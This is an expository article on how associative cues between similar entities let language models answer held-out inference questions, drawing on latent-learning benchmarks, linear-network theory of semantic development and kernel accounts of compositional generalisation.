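# Associative cues: how similarity between entities lets a model answer held-out questions without learning the rule

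## What an associative cue is

An associative cue is a learned link, between two entities or between an entity and its attributes, that lets a language model answer a question correctly without making the inference the question was written to test. Language models learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next word. To test whether a model can draw conclusions from this text, researchers withhold a fact that the rest of the text implies, then ask the model for it and count the right answers. An associative cue gives the model an easier way to find the answer, so the count can't be taken as a measure of inference when such cues are present.

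*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birds. Suppose that all birds have wings and that the experimenters withhold the statement "eagles have wings". A model could deduce it from the facts that eagles are birds and that birds have wings. But it could also produce the statement having learned only that "eagle" appears among the same words as "bird", and that "wings" is one of those words. Lampinen and colleagues write only that the association "may be sufficient". This caution is appropriate, because one correct answer isn't enough to tell whether the model used deduction or resemblance.

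### The parts of a held-out test

An entity is anything the training text describes, such as an eagle, the category of raptors or a film star. An attribute is a property of an entity in that text, such as having wings. A relation connects two entities, as "is a type of" connects eagle and raptor. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write a relation as a function from one entity to another, which makes it easy to see how two facts chain together. Let r₁ map a person to their birth year and r₂ map a year to the country that hosted the Summer Olympics that year. Then r₂(r₁(Scarlett Johansson)) = r₂(1984) = United States.

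The rule, or intended relation, is the inference the test's designers want to measure. In the Olympics question, it is chaining two facts. In other tests, it is reversing a relation (from "eagles are a type of raptor" to "raptors include eagles") or applying a category's property to its members, which is called property inheritance.

A held-out question is one whose answer the training data implies but never states. "Implies" here means entails, as defined in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026). A set of facts entails a further fact if anyone who accepts the set must also accept the further fact. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) list every valid answer to each question, mark those that no training document states, and compute the share of the marked answers that the model produces.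 They report this share separately because a model can score well overall by listing the answers stated in training and leaving out the one that required an inference. They use the term latent generalisation for success on the marked answers when the model works from its trained weights alone.

Many of the tests are multiple-choice. The wrong options are called distractors, and the chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and about 1.6% with the 64 that Lampinen and colleagues use in *Latent learning*. The model doesn't need to see the options. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question. This matters for cues because an association too weak to make a model generate an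 answer on its own can still change which of four fixed options scores highest.

A model can get the relevant facts through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model is then tested without the new documents in its prompt. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the documents in the prompt, so the model can use the sentence "eagles are a type of raptor" when it answers. Lampinen and colleagues tested both methods on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the same invented facts. The model drew more of the implied conclusions when the facts were in its prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on them.

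Whether a model applies a rule or relies on resemblance depends on its training data as well as on where the information is stored. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), networks trained on small synthetic tasks applied a rule to information in their weights but relied on resemblance to examples when the information was in the prompt, the opposite of what we would expect if weights held associations and prompts allowed rules. Pretraining on sequences that demanded rules led the networks to apply rules to information in the prompt too.

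### A toy case with raptors

Lampinen and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model did better than chance on some reversed questions. They suggested that if training includes "birds include eagles" and the test asks for "eagles are a type of bird", a separate training sentence such as "eagles have wings" may give the model another way to reach the answer, "associatively if not logically".

Suppose the training text includes "eagles are a type of raptor", and a test question is "raptors include ...?" with four options. In the text, raptors and every kind of bird have wings, feathers and a beak. A crude model that has never learned to reverse a statement could answer by counting the attributes each option shares with "raptor" and picking the option with the highest count, choosing at random among ties.

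| Distractors | Count for eagle | Counts for the distractors | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, oak, rose | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| robin, salmon, oak | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 50% |
| robin, sparrow, penguin | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 25% |
| robin, sparrow, penguin, after the text adds "talons" to raptors and eagles only | 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 100% |

The crude model scores perfectly when the distractors are a fish and two plants, even though it has reversed nothing, and falls to chance when they are three other birds. The 50% row is closer to a real test, which usually mixes easy and hard distractors. The model gets that score by applying the shortcut perfectly on a test that only half protects against it. Because 50% is twice the chance level on four-option questions, the score could easily be mistaken for partial mastery of the rule.

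The last row is a problem for test designers. Robin, sparrow and penguin are same-branch distractors, meaning they come from the same part of the category tree as the right answer and share most of its attributes. This makes the right answer harder to pick out by association, but a single attribute found only in raptors is enough to undo that. In *Latent learning*, the same-branch options resemble the right answer "aside from the key inferrable characteristics", and talons are one such characteristic. An experimenter could also delete the mention of talons, but then the text would no longer describe how raptors differ from other birds. Experimenters therefore usually reduce cues and seldom remove them.

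A trained network does not literally count attributes, and the toy case leaves out word co-occurrence, which may be a stronger cue than any attribute. The sentence "eagles are a type of raptor" puts the two words near each other. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) presents evidence that models learn this kind of co-occurrence faster and more easily than the fact the sentence expresses. A model that favored words it had seen near "raptor" would choose eagle in every row of the table, and swapping salmon for robin would not change that. It is less certain that real models can use the link in reverse, from "raptor" to "eagle", because they often fail on reversed questions.

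### How the shortcut differs from recall and from proof

A model that has memorised an answer saw it in training, either word for word or in paraphrase, so deleting the exact sentence is a weak safeguard. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training text of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are items that pose the same problem as a test question in other words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

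Invented words avoid this difficulty and allow a direct comparison of recall with resemblance. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities, arranged them in a three-level tree and mixed sentences about them into the continued training of two families of open language models. Entities in the same branch shared attributes. The training text attributed an extra property ("chubbles bragely") to one entity, "bisder", but never to its nearest neighbour, "ruper". After training, the models gave the property the highest probability for bisder, which is memorisation. For ruper they gave it a lower probability, but still clearly higher than that of properties belonging to entities in more distant branches.

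So a property spreads to similar entities beyond what plain recall would explain. This happens even though nothing in the training text implies that ruper chubbles bragely, and there was no rule the models could have correctly applied. If the experimenters had declared the statement true and put it in a test, the same shift in probability would have counted as a correct inference.

Similar subject matter does not help with every test. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Fine-tuning on the training texts closest to MuSR by a numerical measure of meaning barely changed accuracy. Even these texts scored only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means that two texts' vectors point in the same direction, and none of them looked like a MuSR problem.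 The result is therefore evidence against an effect from loose topical similarity, but it leaves open what close similarity between entities can do.

Valid reasoning from other facts is harder to distinguish from the shortcut, because both use statements other than the one being tested. Suppose the training text also says that every bird with talons is a raptor and that eagles are birds with talons. A model can then infer that raptors include eagles without reversing the original sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues call a reversed question non-strict if other facts allow such an inference, and strict if reversal is the only way to answer it. A model that answers a non-strict question from other facts has reasoned, but not by the rule the question was written to measure.

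The shared wings don't support such a conclusion. If "robin" replaces "eagle", the same argument from wings, feathers and beak leads to a false conclusion. This kind of substitution is a fair practical check on whether a route to an answer is a proof or a cue. Even the talons prove nothing if the text merely says that raptors and eagles have them, since other animals might have them too.

The wording of a valid argument can itself be the cue. Lampinen and colleagues note that a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might come to favour "All X include Z" from association alone. That conclusion happens to be valid, but with "some" in place of "all", the same word pattern leads to a conclusion that does not follow.

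It is sensible to guess that an unfamiliar bird has wings because similar birds do, and Lampinen and colleagues treat this kind of association in *Latent learning* as a real mechanism of generalisation. Association counts as a shortcut only when a test is meant to measure something else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to more demanding conditions. Inside a model, the rule and the cue may not be cleanly separable. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) found that the internal features behind property inheritance reflected both category membership and similarity between nouns. If that holds widely, models will sometimes use both the rule and the cue to answer a question.

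### Three places to reduce the cues

To remove associative cues, an experimenter can change the training data, the choice of questions or the answer options.

The most direct work changes the training data. When Sobotka and colleagues deleted the shared attributes from their text, ruper lost its advantage, meaning the models no longer favoured a close neighbour's property over a distant entity's. They took this as confirmation that the models had learned the category tree. The result fits equally well with the models having relied on resemblance alone, because the shared attributes were the only sign of the tree in the text, so deleting them removed both the categories and the cue.

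Lampinen and colleagues made a milder change in their fine-tuning study. They replaced real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". This removes any associations the model learned for those words in earlier training. The new data still contains associations of its own, because the nonsense words keep the real hierarchy of animals and objects. For one group of questions, they therefore limited the training text to a single fact about each category, its parent. This leaves few other cues, and the questions stayed very hard for the model, even with the documents in the prompt.

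Researchers can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to rule out shortcuts through their choice of questions. A model might answer "United States" to the Olympics question because that country and Scarlett Johansson so often appear in the same article. Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appear together in any of roughly 4.8 billion public documents, which stood in for the training sets that most companies do not release. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in a previous dataset were open to shortcuts. Such strict filtering also changes the mix of questions in the test. Of the 7,232 cases that remained, 4,484 ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year somebody was born.

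The easiest way to control which associative cues a model can use is to change the wrong answer options. *COMPS* (2022) consists of 49,280 pairs of concepts, one with a given property and one without it, and a model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the true sentence than to the false one. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual successor, groups the wrong concepts by whether they were picked from the same broad category as the right one, from concepts that share other properties with it, from concepts that appear in similar contexts, or at random. A random concept leaves every cue available. A concept from the same category weakens the cue from category membership but may still differ from the right one in how often it appears near the property word.

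Lampinen and colleagues also guarded against distractors that never fit the sentence, which a model could rule out from the words next to the gap. If "gruds are rony" is right, a distractor might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" is true of some other creature in the data. The later *Latent learning* experiment combines two of the three places, since its reduced-cue version draws both the questions and the distractors from the same branch of the tree.

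## Why trained networks generalise by similarity

Training gives entities with similar attributes similar internal representations, so what the network then learns about one changes its answers about the others. Researchers described this effect decades before large language models, in small networks meant to explain how people know facts such as that robins have feathers. Later mathematical work predicts how far a property learned about one entity will spread to similar ones, and when in training this will produce a false answer.

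### Shared attributes become shared representations

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to switch on the output unit of everyone who completed the fact. Each person had their own input unit, so nothing in the input made Colin more like his sister than like a stranger. These units fed into a layer of only six. After training, one of the six separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation and another encoded the branch of the family, although the training facts never stated anyone's generation or branch. Most of the six did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns of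 activity across the layer.

The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated the procedure from new starting weights. The network answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are thin evidence, but Hinton's argument about them matters more than the score. He argued that a method relying on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would do badly here, because the person in each question had appeared in training with other answers and never with the right one. Co-occurrence therefore favoured wrong answers, and the network must have used the features it had learned to find the right one. Those features also caused a small error in every test, slightly activating the right person's counterpart in the other tree.

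It is hard to say whether this counts as using the rule. Hinton called each step a "micro-inference". One example is inferring that a woman's husband is old because she is old and spouses in these trees belong to the same generation. Enough of these steps together can pick out the right person, but each is a statistical regularity over features rather than a definition of "husband" or "aunt".

David Rumelhart applied the same idea to property inheritance. An earlier model by Ross Quillian stored "can fly" once, with the category bird, and answered questions about canaries by following a link from canary to bird. Rumelhart's network learned the same facts about eight plants and animals without such links, by adjusting connection weights, and the category tree appeared only as a pattern of similarities among its representations. The network was then taught only that a sparrow is a bird, an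 animal and a living thing, and only the weights leading from the new sparrow unit could change. Its representation of the sparrow became similar to those of robin and canary, so it answered that a sparrow has wings and feathers and can fly, although training had never linked these properties to sparrows. These answers match those of Quillian's model. The network's output differs only in having intermediate activations for attributes that vary from bird to bird or belong to other animals.

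Rogers and McClelland (2008) summarise their 2004 book in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*. They build a general theory on networks like Rumelhart's, in which weights hold all semantic knowledge and experience gradually adjusts them. In simulations, Rumelhart's network also made a characteristic mistake. Partway through training, it predicted that pines have leaves, as other plants do, and it corrected the error only later.

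### One distinction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain both the spread and the mistake with exact equations. They made the problem solvable by removing the network's nonlinear steps. An item's input vector x passes through two weight matrices, and the predicted attributes are ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute anything these two can, but the two learn differently.

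The course of learning depends on the table of items and attributes. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any such table as a sum of simple patterns, or modes. The cell for item i and attribute m equals

s₁·v₁(i)·u₁(m) + s₂·v₂(i)·u₂(m) + …

where v is the item's weight in a mode, u is the attribute's weight, and the singular value s is the strength of the mode. In a table of animals and plants, a strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish or trees from flowers.

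During training the network keeps these item and attribute weights, but each mode starts with a strength a close to zero and grows towards s. If every item has its own input unit and appears equally often, the growth follows τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ sets the unit of time. The solution, with a₀ as the starting strength, is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The factor a in the growth equation comes from having two layers, because the weights in each layer scale the changes to the other layer's weights. While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a mode with twice the strength grows twice as fast. Learning a mode takes roughly (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀). A network with one layer follows τ·db/dt = s − b, so the gap between b and s shrinks at the same rate for every mode, and the network learns broad and fine distinctions at almost the same time.

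A table of three birds is small enough to work through:

| | Feathers | Beak | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network is trained on the 0, which falsely marks eagles as having no wings. This table has two modes, with singular values of about 2.73 and 0.73. In the first mode, robin and sparrow each have a weight of 0.63 and eagle has 0.46, while feathers and beak each have 0.63 and wings has 0.46. The first mode therefore predicts 2.73 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.58, for eagle–wings. In the second mode, eagle's weight has the opposite sign to those of the other two birds, and the mode contributes −0.58 to the same cell.

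We now add salmon and trout, which have fins and gills. They share no features with the birds, so their mode gives every bird a weight of 0. The next table shows how three cells change during training, with the starting strength of 0.0001 that Saxe and colleagues used in a simulation.

| Time (in units of τ) | Robin–wings | Eagle–wings | Eagle–fins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
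| 3 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At time 3 the network would choose "wings" over "fins" for the eagle, although eagles have neither in its training data. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) proves that stopping such training early leaves a solution with few effective modes, as the network has at time 3. With vanishingly small starting weights, the second mode would take about 3.7 times as long to arrive as the first, which is the ratio of their singular values. The logarithm in the formula shortens the delay for any actual starting point, and here the second mode takes about 3.25 times as long.

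The prediction for fins stays at zero only because birds and fish are completely separate in the example. Saxe and colleagues' small data set has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one attribute, and the two animals share "can move". The mode common to all four items adds a quarter to the prediction that salmon can fly, the animal–plant mode adds another quarter, and the bird–fish mode then subtracts that half. Saxe and colleagues call these temporary errors illusory correlations and prove that a one-layer network never makes them.

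In noisy data, a group of similar items may be too small to produce a mode that the network can learn. Suppose K_o of N_o items form a group with K_f characteristic attributes out of N_f, and that these attributes occur with probability p inside the group and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns the group only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 attributes and a first factor of 1, a group of 40 items with 40 characteristic attributes reaches 1.26. If nine of those attributes stop being characteristic of the group, the value falls to 0.98 and the network does not learn the group at all. Trimming shared attributes to weaken a cue can therefore abolish the category long before the last of them is gone.

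### How far a new property spreads

Saxe and colleagues also work out what happens when a network that already knows its items learns a new property of one of them. If only the output weights for the new property change, the network's prediction for another item j is

(h_i · h_j) / ‖h_i‖²

where h_i is the middle-layer representation of the item that received the property and h_j that of the other item. The result depends only on how similar the two representations are.

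In the bird example, a new property of the robin spreads to the sparrow at full strength, because the two have identical rows in the table. It spreads to the eagle at a strength of 0.73 when the network has learned only the first mode, and at 0.50 when it has learned both. It does not spread to the salmon. The spread narrows as training goes on, much as children's guesses about unfamiliar properties narrow with age. But even a network that has learned every cell of the table perfectly spreads the robin's new property to the eagle at half strength, whether that property is warm blood or a red breast.

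The spread from bisder to ruper fits the same formula, but only qualitatively. Sobotka and colleagues' training could change the whole model, while the formula describes training in which only the output weights change.

### Why a missing cell can stay filled in

In the eagle example, the 0 in the table is a training target, so a prediction of 0.58 counts as an error until the second mode corrects it. For a held-out question, the cell is empty. The training loss covers only the other eight cells, so the network's prediction for the ninth does not affect the loss.

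If that number, x, is 1, every row of the table is the same and a single mode reproduces it, so the table has rank 1. Any other x requires a second mode. A learner that favours low rank will therefore fill in 1, and because the eight known cells already fit, there is no remaining error to correct. Minimising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, leads to the same choice. The norm is about 3.46 when x is 0, 3 when x is 1, and 4 when x is 2.

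The loss does not favour low rank, so the preference has to come from the training process. According to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), gradient descent with small steps and starting weights near zero tends to find low-rank solutions even when the network is large enough to represent any table. Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, prove that gradient descent with such starting weights recovers the missing entries for a class of symmetric low-rank tables. Depth also matters. In the experiments of *Depth Without the Magic* (2021), ordinary gradient descent changed unobserved cells once the network had two or more layers. A one-layer network would leave eagle–wings at its starting value, because each cell has its own weight and an unobserved cell contributes no error to update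 it.

Researchers disagree about what gradient descent minimises. An early conjecture was that it minimises the nuclear norm, which Huang and colleagues also use in their account of conclusions drawn from newly learned facts. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) constructed counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, and argue that training two layers from infinitesimal weights is equivalent to a greedy search that keeps the rank as low as it can. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes a case in which the missing entry keeps growing as the known entries fit better, so that every norm of the table rises while its effective rank falls. The value a network fills in therefore need not always be sensible. The dispute does not affect the bird table, where minimising either the rank or the nuclear norm fills in a 1.

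The filled-in 1 happens to be right for the withheld fact "eagles have wings", but the same arithmetic gives an equally confident wrong answer for "penguins can fly".

### Which new combinations are sums of familiar parts

In Saxe and colleagues' network, training creates the similarity between eagle and robin. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study what kernel models can do with representations that are fixed in advance. These models answer a new question with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Each input is a combination of components, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity between two inputs depends on how many components they share.

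Their main theorem is that such a model responds to a new combination of parts seen in training by adding up a value for each part. For a pair (z₁, z₂) from the training set, the response is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂). The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model memorise any answer. A pair that never occurred in training has no such term, so the response is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

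A sum of this kind can answer some questions that look like reasoning. A model that has learned A > B and B > C can work out A > C by giving each item a number and subtracting one from the other. It can't do the same for equivalence, where A = B and B = C imply A = C. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and the training data contains none of the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C. The model should score the first two pairs high and the last two low. But the first two scores and the last two have the same total, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), whatever numbers the model gives the items.

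The same problem arises with entities and attributes. Suppose training omits both wings and fins for both the eagle and the salmon. A model that rates wings above fins for the eagle must then do the same for the salmon, because the difference is f₂(wings) − f₂(fins) in both cases. The eagle's similarity to the robin doesn't help, because the two birds are simply different components in this kernel. The model can get the answer if the input also marks the eagle as a bird. The pair bird–wings occurred in training with the robin, so the value learned for that pair also applies to the eagle. The sum is the same whether we call that value a rule about birds or an association between "bird" and "wings".

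Even when a sum could give the right answers, training may produce a different sum that gives wrong ones. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, an input has a context and two features, each pointing to category 1 or category 2, and the context determines which feature counts. The hardest version leaves out every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. The guess "context 1 means category 1, context 2 means category 2" is then right for two-thirds of the training data but wrong for every held-out input. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out inputs, depending on details such as depth and the type of nonlinearity. In an easier version, where the context alone predicts 9/16 of the training answers, a much wider range of models learned the rule.

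Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that a model can learn the right sum and still answer held-out questions poorly. In an addition task, they trained models on pairs that include at least one number from a chosen set of p numbers. The models got the training pairs right but shrank their answers to new pairs by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each component separately. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, and a model that should answer 4 answers about 2.7. The missing third went into memorising exact pairs. Increasing p to 3 raises m to 0.86. Lippl and Stachenfeld named this a memorisation leak, and it complicates the reading of test scores. Worse performance on held-out questions than on trained ones doesn't prove that the model failed to find the rule.

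They then trained three kinds of image network, including Vision Transformers, on versions of these tasks built from pictures of digits and objects. The networks compressed their answers to new sums, and larger training sets reduced the compression, as the formula predicts. On the context task, the networks scored below chance in the hardest version and above chance in the easier ones. This is good evidence that the theory applies beyond kernel models, though only for tasks that a sum of parts can solve. The results match the theory in their overall pattern, but not in exact numbers.

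### What these theories leave out about transformers

Lippl and Stachenfeld leave tests on language models to future work. Saxe and colleagues' equations assume tiny starting weights and do not describe fine-tuning, which starts from a network that already has substantial knowledge. Kernel theory may describe fine-tuning better, since Lippl and Stachenfeld cite earlier work in which kernel models do so accurately under certain conditions. But a kernel model can't form new representations, whereas training a language model from scratch does. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examines where language models' category structure comes from and cites Saxe and colleagues' theory.

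The distinction between a zero and an empty cell is also less clear in text. People rarely write down what an eagle lacks, so most absent facts look like empty cells. But next-word training raises the probability of the word that appears and lowers the probability of all the others, so each "eagles have beaks" makes "wings" slightly less likely in that position. We can't tell from the bird table which effect is stronger in a real model.

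Neither theory has a counterpart to word order, roles or in-context learning. The linear network maps items to attributes and can't take an attribute and return an item, so it can't receive a reversed question. Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles among the abilities that require nonlinear processing. "Raptors include eagles" and "eagles include raptors" contain the same words, so a model has to represent their roles to tell the sentences apart.

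In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues sketch an account that is closer to how language models work. The right output depends on an input, such as a document, and a task cue, such as a question about it. Training teaches the model simple associations among inputs, cues and outputs, and these can be enough to handle pairings of document and question that it never saw. For instance, if a kind of question has only a few possible answers, the model can learn to choose among them whatever the document. They expect training to fail when a new question differs too much from the practised ones for any such association to help, as with reversed questions.

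## The same test with strong and with reduced associative cues

Theories of how networks generalise by similarity describe systems much simpler than a language model. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the effect in transformers, the kind of network that underlies current language models. They trained transformers on invented facts and tested them with strong and weaker associative cues. Scores were lower with the weaker cues. The lower scores have more than one possible cause, because a change that removes a shortcut can also make a question harder for a model that never used it.

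### The semantic structure benchmark

Both versions of the test come from the semantic structure benchmark, which Lampinen and colleagues built for their earlier fine-tuning study. It is based on a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. Each category has between one and six properties of its own and inherits those of the categories above it. The benchmark replaces the real words with nonsense words of four or five letters, whose sound combinations are plausible in English.

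The training text consists of 2,200 short articles of 4 to 20 sentences, loosely in the style of Wikipedia, with some question-and-answer examples. Every fact needed for a test question appears in at least one article, and some appear in several. The benchmark has four types of question, which the table illustrates with real words.

| Question type | Stated in training | Asked in the test |
|---|---|---|
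| Rephrasing | Dogs are a type of mammal | The same fact in other words, with "dogs" still first |
| Reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal | Mammals include dogs |
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded | Dogs are warm-blooded |
| Category holdout | Dogs are mammals, and nothing else about dogs | Anything that follows from that one fact |

The rephrasings check whether the model has learned the material at all. If it can't recognise a fact in slightly different words, we can learn little about reversal from its failure to reverse that fact.

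Each question has four options. The distractors all fit the sentence, but they don't have to resemble the right answer. A question about a property of dogs could have properties of chairs among its options. The original benchmark therefore keeps models from guessing based on sentence structure but leaves most associative cues in place.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and some unexpected reversals

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompted model's advantage over the fine-tuned one was larger on reversals and syllogisms than on rephrasings, and almost absent on category holdouts. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some types of question, including syllogisms.

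The training text offers little to help with the category holdouts, but the prompted model struggled with them too, so a lack of cues in the weights can't fully explain the difficulty. The prompts may be partly responsible. For their largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlap and longer prompts caused interference. They do not name these data sets. If the benchmark was one of them, a fact that appears in five articles would have been missing from the prompt about half the time.

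Fine-tuning on this benchmark produced above-chance reversals, which Lampinen and colleagues tentatively attributed to association. Fine-tuning on separate facts about fictional celebrities produced almost no correct reversals. The contrast fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because the amount of related information isn't the only difference between the two data sets. For example, the celebrities have ordinary-looking names, while the benchmark's animals have nonsense names.

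Lampinen and colleagues had a similar suspicion about a smaller experiment on syllogisms. Each of its 69 training examples named three invented kinds of thing and gave two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp, which combined "all", "some" and "no" with both orders of the nouns. Fine-tuned Gemini did better than chance, perhaps by continuing the word pattern of the premises, although that pattern misleads on most forms of syllogism. The prompted model did much better than the fine-tuned one. Breaking down the scores by form would test this explanation, because a model that relies on the pattern should do well where the pattern is valid and make predictable mistakes elsewhere.

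In another experiment, they cut the articles into single sentences before fine-tuning, so that the model no longer saw several facts about an animal together. When they did this to the original text, scores sometimes fell. The drop could mean that the model had been using neighbouring sentences as cues, or that it needed the surrounding text to learn each fact properly.

Scores rose when Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out conclusions from the articles and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the prompted one. This is a useful way to improve a model, but it weakens the benchmark as a test of inference, because the added text may state the facts that the experimenters withheld. Chaudhry and colleagues, who later used the same method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, think the gains on some reversals most likely came from exact copies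 of test questions in the added text. The method did not measurably improve scores on a second hierarchy for which they had generated no such text.

### A larger benchmark in two versions

Lampinen and colleagues released *Latent learning* in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its experiments train networks from scratch instead of fine-tuning Gemini. A network that starts with random weights has no associations from earlier training. It also starts without the ability to use a prompt, which Gemini gained in pretraining.

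To provide enough data, Lampinen and colleagues copied the original hierarchy nine more times, for a total of 1,100 entities, and generated 11,000 documents. That is ten documents per entity, half as many as in the original benchmark. They also made every word a single token, the unit in which a language model reads text. Most models split an invented word into several tokens, so two names can look alike because they share a token, but whole-word tokens remove this spelling clue.

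The network is a transformer with 12 layers, and it chooses among 64 options. Having that many options makes a lucky guess unlikely but does little to weaken a strong cue. If a model uses association to rule out everything that isn't a bird, and the eagle is the only bird among the options, it will pick the eagle whether there are three wrong options or 63.

The two versions differ in their questions and distractors, which come from the same branch of the tree in the reduced-cue version.

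For each version, Lampinen and colleagues compared two kinds of network. The baseline answers from its weights alone. The other has oracle retrieval, meaning the experimenters always place at least one relevant training document in its context. They call it an oracle because a practical system would have to find the right document itself. The document supplies the premise but not the answer. For "raptors include ...?", it might state that eagles are a type of raptor, and the network would still have to reverse the relation.

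The network with retrieval receives extra documents during training as well as in the test. Some are irrelevant and picked at random, so the network has to learn which to use. Its input window is 1,024 tokens instead of 128, enough for a normal sequence and seven documents of the same length. Lampinen and colleagues did not train it to predict the words of the retrieved documents, so after the same number of training steps, both networks had been trained to predict the same number of words.

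### The results by question type

Lampinen and colleagues show the scores in bar charts but don't give exact figures. With strong cues, both networks did relatively well. They single out reversals, which even the baseline network could answer "fairly well". This is striking because the baseline had no earlier training and got almost no held-out reversals right on a simpler benchmark of unconnected facts.

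On syllogisms, Lampinen and colleagues saw some of what they call associative multi-hop generalisation, in which one association leads to the next, as from "eagle" to "bird" and from "bird" to "wings". They suggest that such chains may also explain the results of experiments in which a model imitated a chatbot it had only read about. They do not comment separately on the rephrasings or category holdouts in the syllogism experiment.

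Both networks scored lower with reduced cues, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer. But retrieval still helped less than it did on most of Lampinen and colleagues' other benchmarks. They think the network with retrieval had too little practice drawing conclusions from its context, because few documents in this benchmark contain both a fact and something that follows from it. Their simpler reversal benchmark supports this explanation. Retrieval worked very well there, but when they removed the training sequences that gave a fact and its reverse together, the network with retrieval answered only about 12% of held-out reversals correctly.

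The network that produced the low score with retrieval had the premise available but had little opportunity to learn how to use it, so the score doesn't measure how hard the questions are for a model that reasons well.

### What changed between the versions

Lampinen and colleagues describe reducing the cues by choosing different questions and distractors. They don't mention deleting any attributes from the training text, although they write in their discussion of the results that performance drops when cues are "removed from the dataset". If eagles and raptors both have wings in one version, they presumably still do in the other. The network can learn the same associations from both texts, but in the reduced-cue version these associations are less useful for telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

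The two training texts may still differ slightly, because test questions must ask about facts missing from training, and a new set of questions therefore requires a new set of missing facts. The two tests then differ in their questions as well as their answer options. If questions from a single branch happen to be about less common facts, or facts with longer chains of premises, scores could fall for that reason alone. Asking the same questions with both sets of distractors would avoid the problem.

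How much the change reduced the cues depends on details that Lampinen and colleagues do not give, such as whether the ten copies of the hierarchy use separate vocabularies. If they do, and if the distractors in the strong-cue version come from all 1,100 entities, about 57 of the 63 wrong options for a typical question would belong to other copies. Their names would never occur in the same documents as the words in the question, so a network could discard them without having learned anything about wings or feathers. That would leave about seven options, including the correct one.

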